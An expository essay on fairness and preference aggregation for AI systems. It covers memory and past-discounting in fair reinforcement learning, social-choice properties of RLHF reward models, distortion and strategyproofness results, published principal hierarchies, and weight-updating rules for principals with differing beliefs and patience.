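A robot needs memory when fairness concerns what people actually receive. If a coin toss decides who gets each day's cake, there is about an 11% chance that Alice or Bob gets at least eight of the ten cakes over ten days. A robot that remembers earlier results can prevent this by giving the next cake to whoever is behind.

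Diminishing returns create the same need. Suppose Alice's benefit from cake is the square root of the total she has received. Her first 10 units add about 3.2 and the next 10 add only 1.3, so the reward for serving her depends on how much she has already had. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all possible histories alike, their totals can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Therefore, no Markovian reward can reproduce the square root in general, though one may exist for a particular environment where no state can recur before the task ends.

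The timing of benefits matters too. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, but under the first plan B waits two months before its deliveries begin. The table scores each plan by the number of doses, in thousands, that the worse-supplied country has received so far.

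| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Equal shipments | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

A planner who checks fairness only at the end considers the plans equal. Adding up the monthly scores gives 60 and 100, while checking every two months gives 40 and 60. Alamdari and colleagues also allow checks triggered by events, such as the delivery of each million doses.

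A finite memory can provably replace the full history exactly when two conditions hold. The record of how well each person is doing must take only finitely many values, and a machine with finitely many internal states must be able to compute the current value from the sequence of events. A record of who had the last cake meets both conditions. Running totals fail the first because they can grow without limit, though an agent whose task has a fixed end can still store them. If the agent also checks fairness every seven days, it needs a counter for the day of the week.

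A larger state takes longer to learn, because the agent rarely sees the same situation with the same totals twice. Alamdari and colleagues therefore have their agent calculate, after each decision, how fair the same action would have been with different past totals, and learn from those imagined cases as well. In a simulated shop that shared doughnuts among five customers, this agent scored higher on fairness than the other learning agents they tried, including one that used a neural network as its memory. It also did best in a simulation of a bank that had to lend equally to two groups and still make a profit.

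### How long to remember

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose that agents gradually forget. Each person's remembered total is

Z(now) = γₚ · Z(before) + u(now)

where u is the latest benefit and γₚ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the past. At 1 the agent remembers everything equally, and at 0 it considers only the current decision. If γₚ is below 1 and no benefit exceeds u_max, the remembered total never exceeds u_max/(1 − γₚ), however long the agent runs.

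Suppose each day's cake is worth at most 1, and the robot stores each person's total in steps of 0.1. With perfect memory, after 1,000 days it must distinguish up to 10,000 possible totals per person, or 100 million combinations for Alice and Bob. With a past-discount factor of γₚ = 0.9, totals stay below 10, so 100 possible totals per person and 10,000 combinations are always enough. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, a learning agent found fair policies with past-discounting but failed with perfect memory as the task grew longer.

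Forgetting also changes what the agent treats as fair. Suppose Alice lives alone for ten days and gets a cake worth 1 every day, and then Bob moves in. Each day, the robot gives one of them a cake, choosing the person so that the smaller of their remembered totals is as large as possible. With perfect memory, Bob gets the next ten cakes. With γₚ = 0.9, he gets five in a row before they start taking turns, and with γₚ = 0.5, he gets only one before they do.

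Kumar and Yeoh think perfect memory may be unfair to Alice here, since nobody else was there to eat her early cakes. They also cite psychological evidence that people care less about events in the distant past. But they accept that old inequalities matter in areas such as healthcare and education funding. If the robot had wrongly passed Bob over while he was living there, a short memory would cancel his claim to compensation. With γₚ = 0.9, a cake from 30 days ago counts about 4% as much as one from today.

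## Language models trained and governed on behalf of many people

To share a cake fairly, Alice and Bob's robot needs each person's valuation of every division. Companies that train language models usually have much less information about the people they serve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they pay annotators to compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. They fit a single reward model, which scores replies, to all the annotators' choices combined. They then train the language model to write replies that score well.

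Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one reply to the other:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a reply scoring 1 point more than another will win 73% of their comparisons, and that one scoring 3 points more will win 95%. The formula suits annotators who share the same values and sometimes make mistakes. If 30% of annotators choose the lower-scoring reply because they want something different, the formula treats the result as if every annotator had a 30% chance of choosing it by mistake.

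### The Borda count inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted to people who disagree ranks replies by Borda count. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Borda count gives a reply 2 points for each annotator who ranks it first, 1 for each who ranks it second and 0 for each who ranks it last. B therefore ranks highest, with 145 points to A's 110 and C's 45, although a majority of annotators prefer A.

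| Reply | Borda points | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 55% | 0.99 |
| B | 145 | 72.5% | 1.52 |
| C | 45 | 22.5% | 0 |

A 55% majority of annotators prefers A to both B and C, and every annotator prefers B to C. The fitted scores nevertheless rank B first and imply that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 45% do. No scores could match all three comparisons, because A's equal win rates against B and C would require B and C to have equal scores, but B always beats C.

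The best fit instead matches each reply's average win rate. It predicts that B wins 63% of its comparisons with A and 82% of those with C, and the average, 72.5%, matches the data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to prove the theorem. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted share of wins against every opponent, so the reply with the higher average must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly drawn replies and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

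Training can make a model almost certain to choose one reply over another that scores only modestly lower. The standard method multiplies each reply's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 10 and the untrained model is equally likely to write A and B, the trained model writes B about 200 times as often as A.

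A small change in how a company prepares the data can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers first replace the annotators' choices for each pair of replies with the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's voting rule. A comes first because it wins both of its contests.

### What comparisons leave out

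B may still be the better reply, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last. Whether B gives people more total utility depends on how strong their preferences are, which the comparisons do not measure. Both sets of utilities below produce the same rankings.

| | 55 annotators value A, B, C at | 45 annotators value A, B, C at | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
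| B is a good compromise | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 550 | 945 |
| A is nearly as good for everyone | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 910 | 505 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such choices, even with unlimited data. They also showed that a Borda count is a kind of sum that replaces each person's utility for a reply with the share of candidate replies that person likes less.

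Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, has a value of 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the other 80%, who find it a slight nuisance. The average value is 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so training removes the information. Borda counts give extreme preferences less weight than sums of utilities do. That hurts the poorer students here, but it also limits the influence of a few people with extreme views.

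The count also depends on which replies are on the list. Suppose the language model produces ten nearly identical versions of A, and annotators split evenly between any two of them. Each version then wins about 51% of its comparisons and B wins 50%, so A overtakes B although no annotator has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to replies in large groups of similar replies. If the ten versions of A together count as one reply, B is ahead again. The designer still has to decide how similar two replies must be to belong to the same group.

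### Unanimous preferences that training can reverse

A Borda count at least respects unanimity, since a reply that everyone prefers to another always gets more points. Reward models can lose this property because they have to score replies that nobody has compared, which they do by applying one formula to a reply's features, such as its length or tone. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied formulas that multiply each feature by a fixed number and add up the results. They proved that such a formula, fitted by any of the usual methods, sometimes ranks one reply above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

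For example, suppose 60 annotators like longer replies, 40 like shorter ones, and all 100 prefer the friendlier of two equally long replies. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to their comparisons of four replies gives these scores.

| Reply | Words | Friendliness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Short and slightly friendlier | 100 | 1 | −0.003 |
| Medium | 200 | 0 | 0.28 |
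| Long | 400 | 100 | 0.51 |

The medium reply is 100 words longer than the short ones and the long reply is 300 words longer, but each beats the short ones 60% of the time. A score based on length alone would give the long reply three times the medium reply's lead over the short ones. The best fit reduces the long reply's lead by subtracting points for friendliness, which only the long reply has much of. This also makes the friendlier short reply score slightly lower than the plain one, although everybody prefers the friendlier one.

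Ge and colleagues proved that the usual fitting methods also violate pairwise majority consistency. This condition requires the fitted scores to follow the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences form a ranking without cycles and the formula can produce it. Every rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair sometimes violates unanimity. Their own rule satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order, skipping any reply that would put the formula in conflict with a unanimous preference.

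More flexible formulas do not necessarily help. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) cite a 2026 proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that the usual fitting methods still violate both conditions when the formula can include powers and products of features, up to a fixed limit. Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each reply's score depart from the formula and look for the smallest departures that satisfy the conditions. These departures exist only for replies that annotators have compared, so a working reward model cannot use them. Even without them, the formula had 16% fewer violations than the standard one on real data that recorded each annotator's choices, but it did not eliminate them.

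### How much average utility training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means the trained model may achieve only half the possible average utility.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number β multiplies the difference in utility. (This β describes the annotators, not the training.) If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

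D = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible replies. The Borda count's distortion is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β, or twice D.

| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit for any method, D | Upper limit for Borda, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss occurs because choices reveal little about how strong a preference is. Suppose β = 5, and 20% of people value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.1. The first group chooses the special reply 99% of the time, and the second group chooses against it 62% of the time. Overall it wins half of its comparisons, like every other reply, so no method can pick it out. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of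 the others, so a model that chooses at random among many replies gets about two fifths of the highest possible average utility.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower limit exactly. It skips the scores and looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. The proof is short. Gölz and colleagues show that if U(x) and U(y) are the average utilities of two mixtures, the share of comparisons that x wins against y is at most

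½ + β · (U(x)/4 − U(y)/(4D))

Let x be the Nash mixture and y the best possible mixture. Since x wins at least half the time, the bracket cannot be negative, and U(y) is at most D times U(x).

A method with a better worst case can still give a worse result in some cases. In the example with 100 annotators, Nash learning would always choose A, because A beats both other replies. If B is the good compromise in the table of utilities, people then get 550 from A instead of 945 from B.

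RLHF does worse when training must keep the model close to its original behaviour, as is done in practice. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β if most comparisons involve a popular reply that the original model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but scores the less popular replies inaccurately, and those are the only replies the trained model can choose between. Nash learning keeps its limit of D because it compares the mixtures of replies that this constraint allows. All these bounds describe the worst case for a single prompt, so they do not predict how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

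### Annotators and principals who misreport

A Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If 36 of A's 55 supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls from 145 to 109 and A wins with 110. C gets 81 points, so those supporters run little risk of electing their real last choice.

Other rules have the same weakness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule doesn't use chance, can produce three or more outcomes, and always makes honesty each voter's best strategy, it is a dictatorship. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, applied this result to a robot that watches several people act, infers what they want and acts for all of them. They simulated two people on a grid of 30 squares. When the two wanted different things, one of them could steer the robot by taking a route she would not have taken for herself.

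Their reply to the theorem is to make dishonesty expensive. Suppose the robot learns by watching people do their own chores, and Alice pretends to love gardening so that it will garden for her. She then has to spend her own time gardening. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe a person's total as

β × (value of own actions) + (value of the robot's actions)

where β is now the importance of the person's own actions. If values are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a lie costs at least β and gains at most 10, so honesty is best whenever β exceeds 10. Smaller values also help. With three voters, three options and a simple vote, the share of possible preferences that can give a voter a reason to lie falls from one third to one ninth when β rises from 0 to 1. Paid annotators are in a different position, since clicking on a reply they dislike costs them nothing.

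Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a single dishonest annotator can make some existing methods perform almost arbitrarily badly by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about, which then dominates the result. But a method that always makes honesty the best strategy may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit for k annotators. For example, a dictatorship, which follows only one annotator, may serve that person at the expense of all the others.

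One proposed method uses the median of the annotators' preferences instead of the average. Suppose three people's ideal weights for brevity are 1, 2 and 6. The average is 3, and the first person can lower it to 1 by claiming −5. The median is 2 in both cases. With enough data, this method is nearly immune to lying and brings the annotators' total satisfaction close to the maximum, but the proof assumes that a model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. That seems unlikely for language, where a longer reply is usually also more detailed.

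Random dictatorship draws one person by lot and does what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's report matters only if that person is drawn. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that one fixed model can give everybody the same expected benefit as this lottery. A lottery may be hard to avoid if the rule must never reward lying. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that, with at least five options and an even number of voters, no deterministic ranking rule treats voters alike, respects unanimity and never rewards lying.

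A company that works with the same annotators for a long time can also adjust their influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes updating each annotator's weight after every round so that honest annotators gain more influence or pay. Critch's rule also shifts weights with experience, but it does so to settle bets rather than to reward honesty.

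### Remedies and how they performed

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of one. A wide range suggests that annotators judged the reply by different standards. They used data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to provoke one. When the researchers ranked replies by the bottom of the new model's range, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The experiment involved two objectives that the researchers already knew about, so it provides little evidence about how well the method works when people's values differ in many ways.

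Developers can also train several reward models, one for each group of annotators with similar preferences. A system can then show a user several replies, choose the one that suits that user, or alternate between the models. In the example with 100 annotators, alternating would give A 55% of the time and B 45%.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that takes account of the groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. With unlimited data, the distortion within every group is at most D, and it approaches 1 if the members of a group share a favourite reply. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. A model can recommend a different coffee to each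 user, but a decision that affects everyone, such as how to divide a shared budget, has to be the same for all of them. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised replies may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

When everybody must live with the same decision, a developer could use max-min training to protect the worst-off group. This needs more data from each person than RLHF usually collects, because one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one that is evenly split and feels strongly. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that max-min training is also open to manipulation. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method maximises total benefit subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. Tightening the limit as far as possible gives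 max-min, so a developer can adjust it to choose a point between maximising total benefit and protecting the worst-off.

Deliberation changes people's preferences before anyone aggregates them. Halpern and colleagues mention the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that helps divided groups find a position they can share. Developers can also ask the public to help write the principles that a model follows. But principles conflict too, and somebody has to decide which one applies to a given prompt.

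### Whose preferences the data contain

The theorems about pooling matter only if annotators' choices express the preferences of the people the model is meant to serve. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the designers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, who wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers. They preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Such annotators are closer to employees applying a company's standards than to voters, and when they disagree, one of them may have made a mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors as society's preferences.

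Some choices may not express preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer questions about values without having a settled opinion. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A decision about data quality can therefore change the outcome as much as the choice of a voting rule. The remaining annotators were not necessarily right, since a thoughtful person may also be inconsistent about a hard case.

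### Published rules for conflicting principals

Companies handle some conflicts through published rules about whose instructions a model should follow, rather than leaving them all to a reward model. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put the company's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products with the model, then instructions from users. Text that the model only reads, such as a web page, has no authority of its own.

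The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses and developers who build on the model) and users. The model should generally trust them in that order, though the constitution leaves room for judgement. An operator may restrict what the model discusses but may not turn it against users. For example, the model should always tell users what it cannot help with, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. The model still owes honesty and consideration to people who are not principals, such as the other side in a negotiation.

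A ranking with limits of this kind is not a weighted sum, because it assigns authority over particular questions instead of comparing the size of gains and losses. Suppose an airline tells its chatbot not to discuss other airlines. If the chatbot must obey however much a traveller would save elsewhere, no fixed weight on the airline's objective is large enough to guarantee this, as with the lexicographic rule that put Alice first. But the chatbot should still help a traveller who has a medical emergency, however much the airline would prefer silence.

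*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues on moral grounds that developers should set a minimum standard before they combine people's preferences, and accepts that this excludes many preferences people actually have. But somebody has to set the standard, and people disagree about that too. The paper cites a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and others that everyone affected should negotiate the standards, which again requires a way to reach a collective decision.

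### From single replies to weeks of work

The theorems about beliefs and discounting assume an agent that acts over time. Training on single replies satisfies only some of their premises, while an agent that works for several people over weeks may satisfy most of them.

| Premise | Training on single replies | Weeks of work for several people |
|---|---|---|
| The principals hold different beliefs | Yes | Yes |
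| The agent observes whose predictions come true | No, because the reply ends first | Yes |
| Benefits arrive at different times | No, the reward model gives one score at the end | Yes |
| The agent can revise its plan after people's priorities have shifted | Hardly | Yes |
| The principals cannot take back control | Does not arise | Usually false |

Differences in belief matter even for single replies. If someone asks a chatbot whether to build Mongin's bridge, people who expect it to end the old way of life and people who expect it to change little may both prefer a reply in favour. The reward model records their unanimous preference but not the predictions behind it. However, the conversation ends before anyone learns how much traffic the bridge attracts, so the model has no bet between the two groups to settle.

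Suppose an agent spends six weeks preparing a product launch for two business partners. One has a discount factor of 0.95 a week and the other 0.8, and they start with equal weights. To keep to its original plan, the agent must give the more patient partner 2.8 times the other's weight by the end of the sixth week. Without a record of the weights, the agent may postpone work it had promised.

The partners may also disagree about a supplier, with one putting the chance of a late delivery each week at 70% and the other at 40%. Under Critch's rule, each late delivery multiplies the first partner's relative weight by 1.75, and each on-time delivery halves it. Neither partner is likely to have agreed to this, and either can probably dismiss the agent if it starts to favour the other.

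Clearly divided authority can prevent some of these conflicts. Anthropic's constitution allows for teams in which one user is in charge of a project's design and another of its resources. The agent then doesn't need to assign weights to the users' preferences on a question that only one of them decides. If they share authority over the launch date, and one wants to launch now while the other wants to wait, the agent needs some other rule.

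## What the results share and where they differ

The two business partners disagree about their supplier and also differ in patience, so their agent has two reasons to change how much weight it gives each of them. One formula covers both reasons, and the earlier rules for changing weights are special cases of it.

### One formula for beliefs and patience

Suppose each principal's utility is a discounted sum of benefits. When judging a plan at the start, principal i multiplies a benefit that arrives at time t after history h by γᵢᵗPᵢ(h). Here γᵢ is i's discount factor, and Pᵢ(h) is the probability of the observations in h under i's prior, taking the agent's actions as given. The agent multiplies each principal's total by a starting weight wᵢ and picks the plan with the highest sum.

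Now suppose t periods have passed and h has happened. The agent can't change earlier benefits, and benefits that depended on other histories will never arrive, so only continuations of h matter. If k more periods bring further events g, the benefit at that point has the factor

γᵢᵗ⁺ᵏ · Pᵢ(h, g) = γᵢᵗ · Pᵢ(h) · γᵢᵏ · Pᵢ(g | h)

The last two terms are the ones principal i would use to judge the future from the present. Adding up all continuations gives Vᵢ(h), the principal's expected discounted utility from now on. The original plan therefore ranks the remaining options by

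Σ wᵢ · γᵢᵗ · Pᵢ(h) · Vᵢ(h)

An agent that updates the weights to wᵢγᵢᵗPᵢ(h) keeps to its plan. An agent that returns to wᵢ may abandon it.

Suppose the more patient partner has a weekly discount factor of 0.95 and puts the chance of a late delivery at 70%, while the other partner's figures are 0.8 and 40%. If four of the first six deliveries are late, the difference in patience multiplies the more patient partner's relative weight by 2.8, and the deliveries multiply it by 1.75⁴ × 0.5² ≈ 2.3. The agent should now give this partner about 6.6 times as much weight as the other.

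If all principals have the same beliefs and the same discount factor, γᵢᵗPᵢ(h) is the same for everyone and only the starting weights matter, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The formula reduces to Critch's rule if they share only a discount factor, and to Millner and Heal's rule if they share only their beliefs. Pitis lets discount factors vary with the state and action, which replaces γᵢᵗ with the product of the factors for the steps taken so far.

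Mongin's theorem concerns a single decision, with the state of the world in place of h. Principal i's utility in state s has the weight wᵢpᵢ(s), and Savage's axioms require the ratio between the principals' weights to be the same in every state. Jackson and Yariv's conditions require the ratio between the terms wᵢγᵢᵗ to be the same at every date. When the principals differ, both requirements push the group towards a dictator.

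Economists who study growth had already let such weights change over time. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) describes a method based on 1984 work by Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey. In it, a planner for people with different discount factors chooses the next period's weights together with consumption and investment.

### Who keeps influence in the long run

The formula also predicts whose weight will dominate. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied whether markets favour traders with accurate beliefs. They proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, discount factors and beliefs alone determine which consumers survive and which see their consumption fall to zero. A survey by Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, expresses this as a survival index:

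survival index = log γ − error of the beliefs

The error is the relative entropy, Σ p(s) log(p(s)/pᵢ(s)), where p(s) is the true probability of event s, pᵢ(s) is the probability the principal assigns to it, and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the principal's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise.

The survival index comes from the logarithm of γᵢᵗPᵢ(h). Each period adds log γᵢ plus the logarithm of the probability that principal i gave to what happened. Over many periods, the average addition approaches the survival index plus a constant that is the same for everyone. The principal with the highest index therefore ends up with almost all the weight.

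Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 in every period. Bob correctly assigns it 0.8 and has a discount factor of 0.90, while Alice's discount factor is 0.95.

| Principal | log γ | Error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, who says 0.8 | −0.105 | 0 | −0.105 |
| Alice, if she says 0.75 | −0.051 | 0.007 | −0.058 |
| Alice, if she says 0.5 | −0.051 | 0.193 | −0.244 |

If Alice's probability is 0.75, she prevails even though Bob's is exactly right. When they start with equal weights, her weight is typically 111 times his after 100 periods. If her probability is 0.5, Bob's weight is typically 16 times hers after only 20 periods. Alice's patience makes up for her error as long as her probability is between about 0.65 and 0.91.

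Giving Bob a larger starting weight only delays the result. If Bob began with 99% of the weight and Alice said 0.75, her weight would typically match his after about 98 periods. Under the conditions of the theorem, any guarantee that keeps Bob's weight from vanishing is therefore incompatible with ex ante Pareto optimality.

The same shift happens in markets without anyone programming it. Blume and Easley show that if traders have logarithmic utility and a common discount factor, their shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities for competing theories do, which is also how Critch's weights change.

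### When the survival index applies

In the economic model, people divide a single good in every period. In a Pareto-optimal division, each person's weight, wᵢγᵢᵗPᵢ(h), times their marginal utility (the benefit of a little more of the good) is equal for everyone. If Bob's weight keeps shrinking relative to Alice's, his marginal utility must keep rising relative to hers, so his consumption approaches zero. The argument needs several conditions.

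- The total amount of the good stays between two fixed positive limits.
- Each person's marginal utility falls as consumption rises, and grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- Nobody gives zero probability to something that can happen.
- The division is Pareto-optimal. Competitive trade achieves this if people can bet on every event, which economists call a complete market.

The simple formula for the error also assumes that events are independent and that their probabilities never change, though the survey has versions for other processes. Alice and Bob's cake violates the condition on marginal utility. With their original values, Bob gets no cake once his share of the weight drops below one third, whereas in the economic model his slice would keep shrinking as his weight fell.

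If the total keeps growing, the shape of the utility functions matters too. Suppose it grows by 5% a period, Bob's utility is the square root of his consumption, and Alice's is −1 divided by hers, so extra consumption soon adds little to her utility. Blume and Easley add a term for growth, which lowers Alice's index (when she says 0.75) to −0.107 and raises Bob's to −0.081. Bob's share of the good now approaches 100%, although Alice's weight still grows faster than his. Her consumption still grows by about 3.6% a period.

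In an incomplete market, accurate beliefs may not protect an investor's share of wealth. In one of the survey's examples, one investor correctly expects an asset to double in value each period, while another wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more, and the accurate investor cannot bet against that mistake. The accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% at date 1 to about 2.5% at date 10. A shared agent has a similar limitation if none of its actions can settle a bet its principals want to make.

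Two principals with the same index both survive, as Alice and Bob would if Alice said about 65%. Their relative weight then has no long-run trend, and each repeatedly holds nearly all the weight. With several principals and at least four possible events, one of them can tie for the highest index and still vanish.

### Foreseen losses and lost bets

Discount factors and probabilities enter the formula in the same way, but they affect the losing principal differently. With discount factors of 0.95 for Alice and 0.90 for Bob, Alice's weight relative to Bob's grows by 5.6% every period, and both can calculate this on the first day. When their beliefs differ, the change in weight depends on what happens. If Alice gives an event a 75% probability and Bob gives it 80%, her relative weight is multiplied by 0.94 if the event occurs and by 1.25 if it does not. These factors average exactly 1 under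 Bob's probabilities and slightly more under Alice's, so neither expects to lose from the disagreement.

An impatient principal trades later influence for earlier benefits, which have usually arrived by the time the influence is gone. A principal who loses a bet may have received nothing, like Bob when the cake turns out to be red. The second loss seems to me to give better grounds for complaint, especially if someone else had the information that would have prevented it.

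Evidence can also stop the losses from a wrong belief. Suppose Alice starts by treating every frequency as equally likely and learns from the outcomes, while Bob knows from the beginning that the probability is 0.8. After 20 periods in which the event occurs 16 times, Bob is ahead by about 1.6 to 1, because Alice's early predictions were poor. After 100 periods with 80 occurrences, Alice is ahead by 22 to 1. Her loss from having to learn grows only with the logarithm of time, while her advantage from being more patient compounds at a constant rate.

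A group can also use its members' knowledge in ways other than shifting weights. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) names three ways a market can come to predict well: balancing traders' beliefs, selecting the traders with better information, and letting traders learn from one another. Selection can never do better than the best-informed member. If Alice says 70%, Bob says 90% and the truth is 80%, averaging gives the right answer, but selection between equally patient principals ends with Alice's 70%, because it has the smaller relative entropy.

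It is harder to say whether impatience can be an error. Pitis asks whether there is an objective time preference, as there may be objective probabilities, and leaves the question open. Facts can settle part of the question, because a discount factor may include a belief. Suppose Bob is as patient as Alice but thinks the robot has a 5.3% chance of breaking down for good in each period. He then multiplies future benefits by 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90 per period. The formula gives him the same weight whether 0.947ᵗ is part of his discounting or his probability for a history without breakdowns. But repair records might change his mind about breakdowns. If he instead simply likes to have things sooner, there may be no mistake to correct.

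### Why fairness is a separate problem

The combined formula starts from a weighted sum, while a max-min rule does not use a sum. An agent that follows a max-min rule may need to remember what people received instead of what they predicted.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example in which either Alice or Bob, chosen at random, receives 4 units. The agent then gives 4 more units to one of them, and its score is the smaller of their two totals. An agent that remembers who received the first units gives the next 4 to the other person and always scores 4. Without that memory, it gives them to the same person half the time and scores 2 on average.

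Maintaining this memory can be difficult in practice. To update weights for beliefs and discounting, an agent needs its observations, a record of its steps, and the principals' predictions and discount factors. To update totals, it must keep measuring benefits after training ends. Vamplew and Foale point to robots that learned to fold clothes and handle fluids using rewards calculated from thermal-camera and motion-capture data. A home is unlikely to have that equipment.

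A model that estimates the rewards can replace the measurements, but it may change which policy is best. In the example, the model's estimate of the first benefit would be the average, 2 units each, whoever had received the 4. If the agent could choose a safe plan that gives both people 3, it should refuse only if it will see who gets the first 4 units. An agent that trained with real rewards and then had to rely on estimates would refuse the plan and average 2. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the estimates from the start if the real rewards will not be available later.

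### What each result assumes and rules out

| Result | Main assumptions | What fails | What restores consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Shared probabilities, expected utility, Pareto indifference | Nothing; fixed weights work, and over time they also need a shared discount factor | No change needed |
| Mongin | One decision, different priors and utilities, Savage's axioms, strong Pareto | Every group preference, if priors and utilities are diverse enough | Utilities that depend on the state, or a weaker Pareto condition |
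| Critch and Russell | Different priors, a sequence of observations, ex ante Pareto optimality | Fixed weights | Multiplying each weight by the probability the principal gave to the observations |
| Jackson and Yariv | Different discount factors, respect for unanimity, the same stationary ranking at every date | Every rule except dictatorship | Multiplying each weight by the principal's discount factor every period, as Millner and Heal propose |
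| Pitis | Different discount factors, expected utility, Pareto indifference, time consistency, no zero weights | A reward that depends only on the original state and action | One stored number per principal |
| Skalse and Abate | Shared beliefs and discount factor, a max-min or similar ranking of policies | A single Markovian reward, except in special cases | Separate values for each principal, plus a record of benefits if fairness concerns outcomes |

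### Whether a larger state rescues the single reward

For principals with different beliefs or discount factors, the theorems rule out fixed weights and rewards that ignore the past. A single scalar reward is still possible because the state can contain the current weights. With different beliefs, the designer must also give the agent the prior of the imaginary principal in Critch's proof. An agent that learned its probabilities only from experience would judge plans by the frequencies it had seen rather than by Alice's and Bob's beliefs.

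The five axioms of Bowling and colleagues explain why memory helps in some cases and not in others. A plan for principals with different discount factors maximises the expected value of a number that depends on the whole history, so it satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. It violates only the fifth, under which an extra first step may weaken a preference but not reverse it. Adding the weights to the state removes this violation. A max-min rule for final benefits also assigns a number to each history, so adding a record of benefits to the state works too. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the agent could receive a reward equal to each increase in the smaller total.

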